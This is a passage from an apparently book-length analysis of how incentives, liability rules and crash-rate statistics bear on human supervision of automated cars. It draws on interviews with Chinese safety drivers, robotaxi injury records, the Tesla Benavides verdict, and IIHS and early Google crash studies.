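Hired operators have to watch the road to keep their jobs, but car owners who watch it lose some of the convenience they are paying for. A company that tests carefully covers fewer miles for the same money. How well people supervise a car therefore depends partly on who bears the consequences when supervision fails, and employers, courts and regulators can change that.

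### What operators stand to lose

For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers, nine of whom had left the job, from eight Chinese companies. Most had previously driven taxis or trucks or worked as drivers on gig platforms, and had few other ways to earn money, which makes dismissal a serious threat. One said that the pay wasn't very good but covered their needs, and that the insurance and housing fund made the job much better than driving for Didi, a ride-hailing company.

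The employers judged operators on mileage, working hours and above all accidents. Eight participants said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. But an individual operator's accident record is a poor guide to how attentive they are. An attentive operator can be hit from behind, and the operator in Tempe had a good record until the night of the crash.

Chinese traffic law also held safety operators responsible for what the car did. If the software broke a traffic rule, the operator lost licence points. One participant's company paid some compensation, but it could not restore the points, which matter a great deal to people who drive for a living. Two-thirds of the participants thought their company divided responsibility unfairly. One pointed out that operators may be blamed for causing a crash if they take over just before it, or for failing to act if they don't.

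Participants described several rules for assigning blame. The table sets out the incentives that each rule seems likely to create, which nobody has measured.

| Company's rule | Behaviour it rewards | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every accident is the operator's responsibility | Attention and early takeovers | Punishes operators for failures that nobody could have caught |
| The company takes full responsibility if the operator did not intervene | Leaving the software alone | An operator may be better off letting a crash happen |
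| The operator's responsibility may be reduced in automated mode, unless they were distracted or asleep | Attention | Requires evidence of what the operator was doing |
| An experienced operator answers for accidents by the novice they trained | Careful training | Gives the trainer a reason to hide a novice's mistakes |

The best of these rules seems to be the one that reduces operators' responsibility unless they were distracted, because operators control their attention but not always the outcome. The second rule may do less harm in practice than it appears to, because participants said they would try to prevent a crash even if standing by would clear them of blame. However, one said they didn't know what colleagues would do.

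Fear can also keep operators from reporting problems. One participant avoided asking a manager about simple problems for fear of seeming incompetent. Another, who wasn't an engineer, didn't report suspected faults until certain of them, although test programmes need early, uncertain reports. A third had repeatedly reported the same fault at one intersection without seeing it fixed, and felt ignored.

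High stakes may help operators concentrate. Of the 26 participants, 24 said that supervising took more attention than driving, and few had noticed their attention fade. They explained that their own safety and job performance depended on how safely and how well the car drove. Their drives usually lasted no more than an hour, on busy city streets where something was always happening, which may explain why their accounts differ from the simulator studies, in which attention declined within 20 minutes. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that people may not want to admit neglecting their duties, so the interviews are better evidence of what operators think the job demands than of how well they do it.

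### Taking over early or waiting

Employers in the Chinese interviews resolved the conflict between safety and test data in opposite ways. One company asked operators to wait longer before taking over, so that it could see how the car reacted. At another, a manager told its operators to take over promptly whenever something felt wrong and never to test the car's limits.

The supervisor of the car approaching a stationary truck at 20 metres per second has about 51 metres, or two and a half seconds, in which to notice the problem and start an emergency stop. If they deliberately wait two seconds to see what the software does, they have 11 metres left, or about half a second. If they then brake half a second too late, the car hits the truck at about 26 miles an hour.

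To generate training data, test drivers on Tesla's "Rodeo Team" deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened only at the last possible moment, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*. Such data are valuable because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, but other people on the road share the risk without agreeing to it.

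Operators may ignore the company's instructions in an emergency. Chu and colleagues' participants said they took over by instinct when they felt in danger, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in risky situations even if the car might be right. The instructions can still do harm, because an operator told to wait may recognise the emergency only when little time is left to react. Instinct can also lead to needless takeovers, which carry their own risks.

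A developer can avoid some of this conflict by staging dangerous scenes on a closed course, or by letting operators take over early and simulating what would have happened otherwise. The simulation has to predict how other road users would have behaved, so it cannot fully replace letting the car continue. Still, having that option makes it harder to justify asking an operator to delay taking over in traffic.

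### Injuries to test drivers

Operators also risk injury from cars that brake when they shouldn't. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites a review by the technology news site TechCrunch of workplace injury records that companies had submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The review found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 among people testing cars from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

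Eleven of the injuries in 2025 were at Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. They occurred in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and hard braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop. SlashGear described another who took 175 days off after a car braked hard for children in its path. The unexplained stop may have been a software error, though braking hard for the children may have been correct.

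Zoox drivers reported that their cars sometimes braked for debris that wasn't there. They also described abrupt stops when an internal fault shut down the whole automated system. Some told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Waymo responded that safety was its main priority, and Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

Both companies pointed out that they had driven millions of miles with operators aboard, which suggests that injuries were rare, but calculating a rate would require the miles driven in the same two years. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, particularly Waymo, expanded testing. The increase therefore doesn't show that the cars were getting rougher. Some of Waymo's incidents happened at service depots rather than on the street. The records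 cover workers, not passengers, and operators who fear for their jobs may not report minor injuries.

Attentive supervision gives operators little protection against this kind of harm, because the car brakes before they can react. It can even add to the danger, because operators keep their hands near the steering wheel so that they can take over quickly. One Waymo driver was hurt when the wheel turned suddenly and caught his hand. A developer could protect its operators by making the software slower to brake, but a similar one-second delay in Uber's software left Herzberg without automatic braking when she needed it.

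Using a contractor may also weaken Waymo's incentive to fix the problem, because Waymo controls how hard its cars brake but Transdev has to replace the injured driver. How much this matters depends on whether the contract passes the cost of injuries back to Waymo.

### What owners gain by looking away

An owner gets comfort and free time from partial automation on every trip, and rarely suffers for inattention. Suppose a car needs a human to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and its owner looks away for a third of the time. On a 30-mile commute, the chance that the car needs the owner to intervene while the owner is looking away is about one in 1,000. From the other 999 commutes, the owner learns that looking away is harmless. An owner who makes 500 commutes a year would be looking away during a failure about once every two years, and some of those failures would not cause a crash.

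The owner's physical risk is therefore a weaker deterrent than it seems. Other people also bear part of that risk, including pedestrians, who lack the protection of a car. An employer that reviews video every week can make consequences for looking away far more frequent than crashes. Cars can similarly lock inattentive drivers out of the automation, but losing a convenience is a milder penalty than an operator's loss of income.

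Some owners also do unpaid work that resembles testing. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving and noted that owners discuss software updates and driving habits in well-organised communities. Fortune (2025) described detailed performance data that one person collects with help from the Tesla community. These exchanges could help owners learn where the software goes wrong, much as operators learn from colleagues. They could also tempt an owner to wait and see what the car does. One of the Chinese operators occasionally did this on empty roads out of curiosity, despite knowing that the employer's system might record it.

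### Test miles and launch dates

Careful supervision benefits a company if it prevents a crash like the one that ended Uber's programme in Arizona, but it adds to wage costs and slows testing every day. Uber put one operator in each car instead of two so that it could run more cars. Tesla now faces similar accusations in a federal lawsuit.

According to The Next Web, Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston, alleges that he was the only manager for 38 operators working around the clock, although Tesla's own limit was 15 per manager. One person could not be on duty for every shift, even if the operators were spread evenly over three shifts and only about 13 worked at once, which is within the limit. Medrano says he was asleep when he answered a call about a collision at 2:05 a.m., gave the operator bad advice and had no memory of it the next day. He says a human resources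 representative then told him to set his phone to Do Not Disturb.

BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* reports Medrano's claim that Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. Tesla has not commented publicly, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, even attentive operators had nobody reliable to call at night.

Launch dates also put pressure on staff elsewhere in a company. Carrier Management (2026) published interviews with a former Tesla engineer and nine former labellers, whose job was to mark good and bad driving in recordings to help improve the software. Staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the system before public events such as the launch of the Austin robotaxis in June 2025. Those interviewed said that the software had still struggled recently to avoid emergency vehicles and to stop for school buses,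 while executives increasingly promoted its safety. Their accounts are harder to dismiss because ten people described the same weaknesses, though former employees may hold grudges.

### The Benavides verdict and the name Autopilot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

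McGee settled with the plaintiffs. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If the compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

The plaintiffs made four claims: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two before the trial (Stempel, 2025). The verdict therefore concerns the car's design and warnings, and is not a direct ruling on whether "Autopilot" is a misleading name. The name may still have mattered, since jurors could compare Tesla's marketing with what the system did, as Electrek pointed out.

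Among the design defects the plaintiffs alleged was that drivers could turn Autopilot on outside its operating domain, including on the two-lane street where McGee crashed, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. They argued that Tesla should have blocked this and equipped the car with a camera to monitor the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim go to trial partly because owners might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

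The main objections come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and three other groups. In their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by the standards of its time. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which they say overrode the car's safety features. The case is an imperfect example of automation complacency because McGee was partly driving the car himself, though he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

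The groups also warn that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and might be hit from behind. The injuries to Waymo and Zoox operators show that this danger is real. The warning doesn't apply to a driver-facing camera, which doesn't operate the brakes. GM's Super Cruise had used such a camera, and had been restricted to mapped highways, since 2017. This shows that a carmaker could provide both the camera and the restriction, though it doesn't prove that ordinary buyers expected either in 2019.

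Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Benavides's estate and Angulo replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

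California's DMV challenged Tesla's marketing more directly, accusing the company of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and threatening its licence to sell cars in the state. By February 2026 Tesla had avoided a halt to its sales, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A regulator can use such a threat to make a company rename a product before anybody is hurt. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, by which time Tesla had replaced both the software and its method of monitoring drivers.

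### Whether blaming the driver makes supervision safer

Tesla argued in the Benavides case that McGee deserved sole blame, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". A trade association of manufacturers has since told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This position has a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because drivers who know they will be held responsible for a crash have a reason to watch the road, and might relax if they thought the manufacturer would pay.

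Some evidence supports this. In DeGuzman and Donmez's simulator, for example, the responsibility training improved drivers' behaviour. Chu and colleagues had no doubt that strict rules could strengthen operators' sense of responsibility, but also thought such rules infringed operators' rights. However, McGee was legally responsible for his driving and still reached for his phone. Uber's operator in Tempe was also legally responsible, and later received a criminal sentence while the company faced no charges. People seldom consider a possible lawsuit before glancing at a phone, particularly if they expect the car to handle the driving.

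Manufacturers do make that kind of calculation. Suppose a better monitoring camera would cost $50 a car, or $50 million for a million cars, and would prevent one crash like McGee's, which caused a loss of about $129 million. The camera would be worth fitting, but if the driver took all the blame, the company would save nothing in damages. If the company had to pay a third of the loss, it would save $42.6 million, which is still less than the cameras cost. Fitting them would save the company money only when punitive damages are added, bringing its total to $243 million.

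The same figures support the business groups' warning about excessive damages. Tesla's bill is nearly twice the loss the jury found, and a company facing such bills might withdraw a useful feature instead of improving it. Damages of that size would be about right if the company paid for only half of such crashes. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California state courts in 2023, and many other lawsuits over its automation were dismissed or settled, so it is hard to know what share of the losses Tesla has paid. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that damages encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Its members earn their living from such cases, but the camera example shows how the incentive could work.

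Limiting punitive damages to three times compensation would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. Tesla would still pay some $170 million in total, more than the whole loss, so Electrek's warning that the limit would largely remove this incentive seems too pessimistic for this case. Removing punitive damages altogether would weaken the incentive much more. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) favours this because the jury found McGee mainly responsible. But a company responsible for a minority of the harm can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so Tesla's 33% share does not settle whether it should pay punitive damages.

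Holding the manufacturer partly liable does not have to excuse the driver. The jury assigned McGee most of the responsibility, and a driver can still be prosecuted whatever the manufacturer pays. Drivers are unlikely to become much less careful because the manufacturer might share the damages. But the manufacturer can design the car to detect when its driver is searching for a phone, and liability gives it a financial reason to do so.

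## How crash rates are counted and compared

The usual way to check whether training, monitoring and incentives reduce crashes is to compare crash rates. A crash rate is the number of events divided by the miles driven, and both numbers depend on which events and miles are included. Over the same miles, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 83% above human drivers' or 68% below it, depending on which events count as crashes.

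The broadest count includes every contact, even a parking gate's arm touching the roof. Narrower counts cover only the crashes that companies must report to a regulator, those a person would typically report to the police, those that injure someone, or those that kill someone. Minor contacts are common enough to give a precise rate, but their rate is a poor measure of danger, and human drivers seldom report them. Deaths matter most and are almost always recorded, but they are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before there is enough data to tell whether it causes fewer than human drivers do.

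A crash rate from supervised miles measures the software and the supervisor together, while a rate from driverless miles measures the software and its remote staff. Crashes that a supervisor prevents aren't counted, so pooling the two kinds of miles makes it impossible to tell how much the supervisor contributed.

### What companies must report

The main American source of crash reports is the Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact, but it also includes some crashes that happened under manual control. A car can count as involved without touching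 anything, for example if its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Partial automation (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
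| Other damage above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Before June 2025, companies had to report even the slightest contacts involving automated driving systems. The exemption in the last row could remove many of these reports, since the automated vehicle was stationary in 58% of the incidents from 2021 to 2024 that IIHS analysed. A drop in reports after that date is therefore poor evidence that the cars improved.

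Crash reports filed under the order are a poor basis for comparing owners with hired operators. A company only has to report crashes it knows about, whether from the car's data, a complaint, a lawsuit or the news. A robotaxi company learns of almost every crash its cars have, while a carmaker may never hear about a customer's crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) puts the expected number of crash reports at about 5,425 a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2, although Level 2 cars are far more common. This is partly because companies must report more kinds of crash for automated driving systems.

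The order also does not require companies to report mileage. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location and to keep one up-to-date record for each crash. The following month, NHTSA declined to change the order, saying that it exists to find defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. NHTSA also objected to the extra burden on companies, an objection that is weak for robotaxi companies, which already track their vehicles, but stronger for carmakers with millions of privately owned cars. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen the question.

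### Why disengagements do not measure safety

California used to collect more data. Its earlier rules gave companies ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death, according to the California Code of Regulations. Companies testing automated vehicles also reported their miles and disengagements to the state's DMV every year, but stopped once they moved to commercial service. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that the state had defined disengagements too loosely for companies to report them consistently.

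The main problem with disengagement counts is that they include the failures a supervisor catches but not those the supervisor misses. An operator who slept through every failure would record no takeovers. A precise definition would not have solved this. In the earlier hypothetical example of better software with a less attentive operator, disengagements would fall by about 90% while missed failures doubled.

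Takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary distort the figure in the other direction. A company that tells its operators to take over at the first sign of doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warned that judging companies by disengagements per mile gives them a reason to improve the number instead of safety. They thought the trend in that rate could still help a company plan its tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argued against extrapolating the trend to support safety claims in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

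California dropped disengagement reports in its April 2026 rules because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports had not provided meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the new monthly and quarterly reports also cover miles travelled, braking events and immobilized vehicles, and collision reports follow NHTSA's.

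The new measure leaves out routine and precautionary takeovers, but may also omit some important ones. In the Tempe crash, the software wrongly predicted where a pedestrian was going, but it did not break down. If a company does not class such an error as a malfunction, it could leave out a takeover that saved someone's life. The braking reports might capture some of these cases, but not those in which the operator steered away.

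### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger used the federal reports to calculate a crash rate. They started with 1,692 records for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and sometimes more than one company had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, duplicated the reports of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

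The researchers then read the written accounts. They excluded 239 incidents because the automation was not on (107), the incident was not on a public road (88) or it was not really a crash (76), with some incidents failing more than one test. They also excluded two incidents whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes. They still counted a crash as automated if an operator had taken over just before impact to try to avoid it.

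Next, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off, but generally not one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the 736 crashes.

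Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles over the period, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The table recalculates the comparison using other counts from the study. The first three rows all use the human rate for police-reported crashes.

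| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |
| Police-reportable, with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
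| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | Too few miles to tell |

The first row is misleading because it compares every crash Waymo reported, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police. The second depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 police-reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

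As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had rejected. They took this to mean that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But the rejected group is so large that its 16% comes to about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. This does not prove an undercount, because police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car. Increasing Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below the human rate.

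### Differences between cities

Waymo's advantage varied widely between cities. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from crash counts, assuming that crashes occur independently.

| | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million (range) | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
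| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% below.

Waymo's advantage was smaller in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers there had a much lower crash rate than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If the city's dense streets produce more crashes per mile than its surroundings, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The damage threshold for police reporting also varies by state. It was $300 in Arizona, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which should raise the human rate in Phoenix.

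Combining the cities barely distorts the overall result, even though Waymo drove 32% of its miles in San Francisco and human drivers only 12% of theirs. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles changes the overall difference from 68% to about 67%.

The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they published few or no mileage figures. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes, Zoox had 10 and the rest had 10 between them. About 35% of Cruise's crashes were police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but that does not mean Cruise crashed more often per mile, because a company with fewer minor crashes would also have a higher share of police-reportable ones.

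The same gap affects Waymo's other 25 crashes, because most of them happened with a driver in the car and Waymo's published mileage covers only driving without one. The study is therefore good evidence about driverless Waymo cars but cannot show how much trained operators reduce crashes.

### How many miles are enough

A fleet with no deaths so far has an observed death rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after N miles without a death is about 3/N. This is the rule of three, also used to calculate the number of staged faults needed to test a safety operator.

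The US death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is about 3/N at 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better than the national rate. That rate fell to an estimated 1.20 in 2024, which raises the requirement to 250 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues cite 275 million for the 2013 rate of 1.09. A single death raises the upper bound to about 4.7/N, so the fleet would then need about 375 million miles to show that it beats the 2023 rate.

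A national average is a poor benchmark for robotaxis that drive only on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes on non-freeway roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, so it can't be compared directly with the national rate, but it suits a fleet that records its own cars' crashes. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher.

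Waymo had 50 million miles, which puts the upper bound on its fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. The study found a lower rate of less serious crashes, which is encouraging but does not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile.

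Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95% figure means cars with a death rate above the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the cars are safer than the benchmark. Other evidence can change how many miles a developer needs. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculated that someone already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million for someone only 10% confident. The lower figure is useful only if good engineering evidence justifies such high confidence before road testing begins.

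The calculation also assumes that the software and conditions stay the same. After a major update or a move to a new city, the car may behave differently than it did over the earlier miles. For supervised cars, the kind of supervisor has to stay the same too. A clean record with trained operators is weak evidence of the risk when customers supervise.

### Making a comparison fair

Human drivers don't report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS. Some don't report because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Companies have good reason to file federal crash reports, because failing to file one risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

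Researchers can correct for unreported human crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. If half go unreported, the human rate rises from 4.06 to about 8.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 7.45 for all of Waymo's reported crashes. But Waymo's total includes contacts so slight that a human driver might not remember them. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the automated total. Researchers can also count only crashes with a serious injury or an airbag deployment, which people are more likely to report, but this leaves fewer crashes to compare.

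Severity and underreporting are not the only differences to adjust for.

| Difference | How it can distort the result | What the IIHS study did |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Crash rates differ between freeways and city streets | Excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes occurred; did not match speed limits |
| City | Traffic and police reporting vary | Compared the same urban areas, but not the same neighbourhoods |
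| Vehicle age | Newer cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance systems | Included human-driven vehicles of all ages |
| Driver population | The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers | Used the average |
| Passengers | A car with nobody aboard has fewer people to injure | Reported occupancy but did not adjust for it |

Speed limits may greatly affect the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo did a larger share of its driving on slow streets, though nobody can confirm it without mileage for each speed limit. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) matched vehicle type and road type as well as location.

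Empty cars affect the injury figures in particular. Nobody was aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused no injury, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Waymo's 81% advantage in injury crashes is therefore partly due to cars with nobody aboard. Driving without passengers prevents some injuries, but that reduction isn't evidence of how well the car avoids collisions.

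The right human benchmark depends on what the comparison is for. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including the bad ones. An engineer may care more about whether the software matches a sober, attentive driver. Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who carry passengers on the same streets. Their Uber data came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, but their driverless data came from 2022 and 2023. They concluded that the samples were still too small to show whether the driverless cars or the Uber drivers were safer.

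For partial automation, the most useful benchmark would be the same owners driving the same cars by hand on the same kinds of road. Comparing owners who use the automation with the average American driver would credit the automation with any benefit from newer cars, more careful owners or easier roads.

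## What test programmes with trained operators recorded

Google began testing automated cars on public roads in 2009 with a trained person at the wheel. For years its crash record was almost the only one outsiders could study, so early findings about automated test cars are mostly about Google. Google filed 84% of the accident reports that California received from companies testing automated cars between September 2014 and March 2017, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. The state had issued 30 testing permits by May 2017, but only five companies had reported an accident.

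### Google's cars, 2009 to 2016

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, counted 11 crashes in 1.2 million automated miles up to September 2015, or 9.1 per million. All 11 crashes and 99% of the miles were Google's. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2013. Schoettle and Sivak raised that to 4.1, still less than half Google's rate, to allow for the 60% of damage-only crashes and 24% of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

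Schoettle and Sivak found that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (4.5 to 16.3 crashes per million miles for the cars, 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers), so they did not conclude that the cars were worse. The overlap is slight, though. At the human rate of 4.1 crashes per million miles, the cars would have had about five crashes rather than 11, and the chance of 11 or more is only about 1.4%. Excluding two crashes that happened as the operator was trying to take over leaves nine, and the chance of nine or more is about 7%. Schoettle and Sivak counted these two because the trouble had begun in automated mode.

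Even if the excess was real, it was not very alarming. In eight of the 11 crashes the automated car was stationary or moving at 5 miles an hour or less, and eight were rear-end collisions. The other driver was at fault every time, and the four injuries were minor. Goodall (2021) reported in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that Californian test cars more generally were hit from behind in 73% of their crashes in automated mode.

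A study that Google commissioned from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) covered nearly the same miles and reached a more favourable result. Its researchers sorted crashes by severity, with the top two levels covering injuries, airbag deployments, towed cars, violent impacts and damage of at least $1,500. Google's cars had 3.2 such crashes per million miles, compared with a national rate of 4.2 after correction for unreported crashes. Google's rate was based on only four crashes in about 1.3 million miles, and two more would have put it above the national rate.

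The institute also had a better comparison for minor crashes, an earlier study that had recorded more than 34 million miles of volunteers' everyday driving. Its video and motion sensors captured even slight contacts that nobody reported. The volunteers had higher crash rates than Google's cars at every level of severity. The difference was clearest for the least serious contacts, where there were enough events to compare.

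Teoh and Kidd (2017) read the written account of each crash involving a Google test car and judged whether it was serious enough for the law to require a police report. They found a rate of such crashes 64% below that of human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues. The human rate leaves out crashes that drivers should have reported but didn't, so the comparison may understate Google's advantage.

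| Study | Google crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Google's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak | All | Police-reported, plus an estimate of unreported ones | More than double |
| Virginia Tech Transportation Institute | Injury, airbag, towing, violent impact or at least $1,500 of damage | National estimate, including unreported ones | 24% lower |
| Teoh and Kidd | Serious enough to require a police report | Police-reported | 64% lower |

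The results differ mainly because the studies treated minor crashes differently. Schoettle and Sivak counted all of Google's, but the total for human drivers, even after correction, left out contacts that caused no damage. The other two studies excluded Google's slightest crashes, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves so few crashes that the percentages are rough.

All three studies compared trained staff in well-maintained cars with the general public. Manual driving by Google's staff is a closer comparison because it involved the same fleet. The cars covered about 57% of their total distance in automated mode, so they must have covered roughly 0.9 million miles under manual control. They had five crashes in that distance, or 5.5 per million miles, compared with 9.1 in automated mode. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance, and staff may have driven manually on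 different kinds of road. Still, these figures provide no evidence that supervised automation had a lower crash rate than manual driving by the same company's staff.

By August 2016 the total was 14 crashes in 2.1 million automated miles, according to *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*. The software was also improving. Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars are getting better at autonomy* (2017) reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles in California in 2015, and 124 in 635,868 miles in 2016. The average distance between disengagements rose from about 1,240 miles to 5,130.

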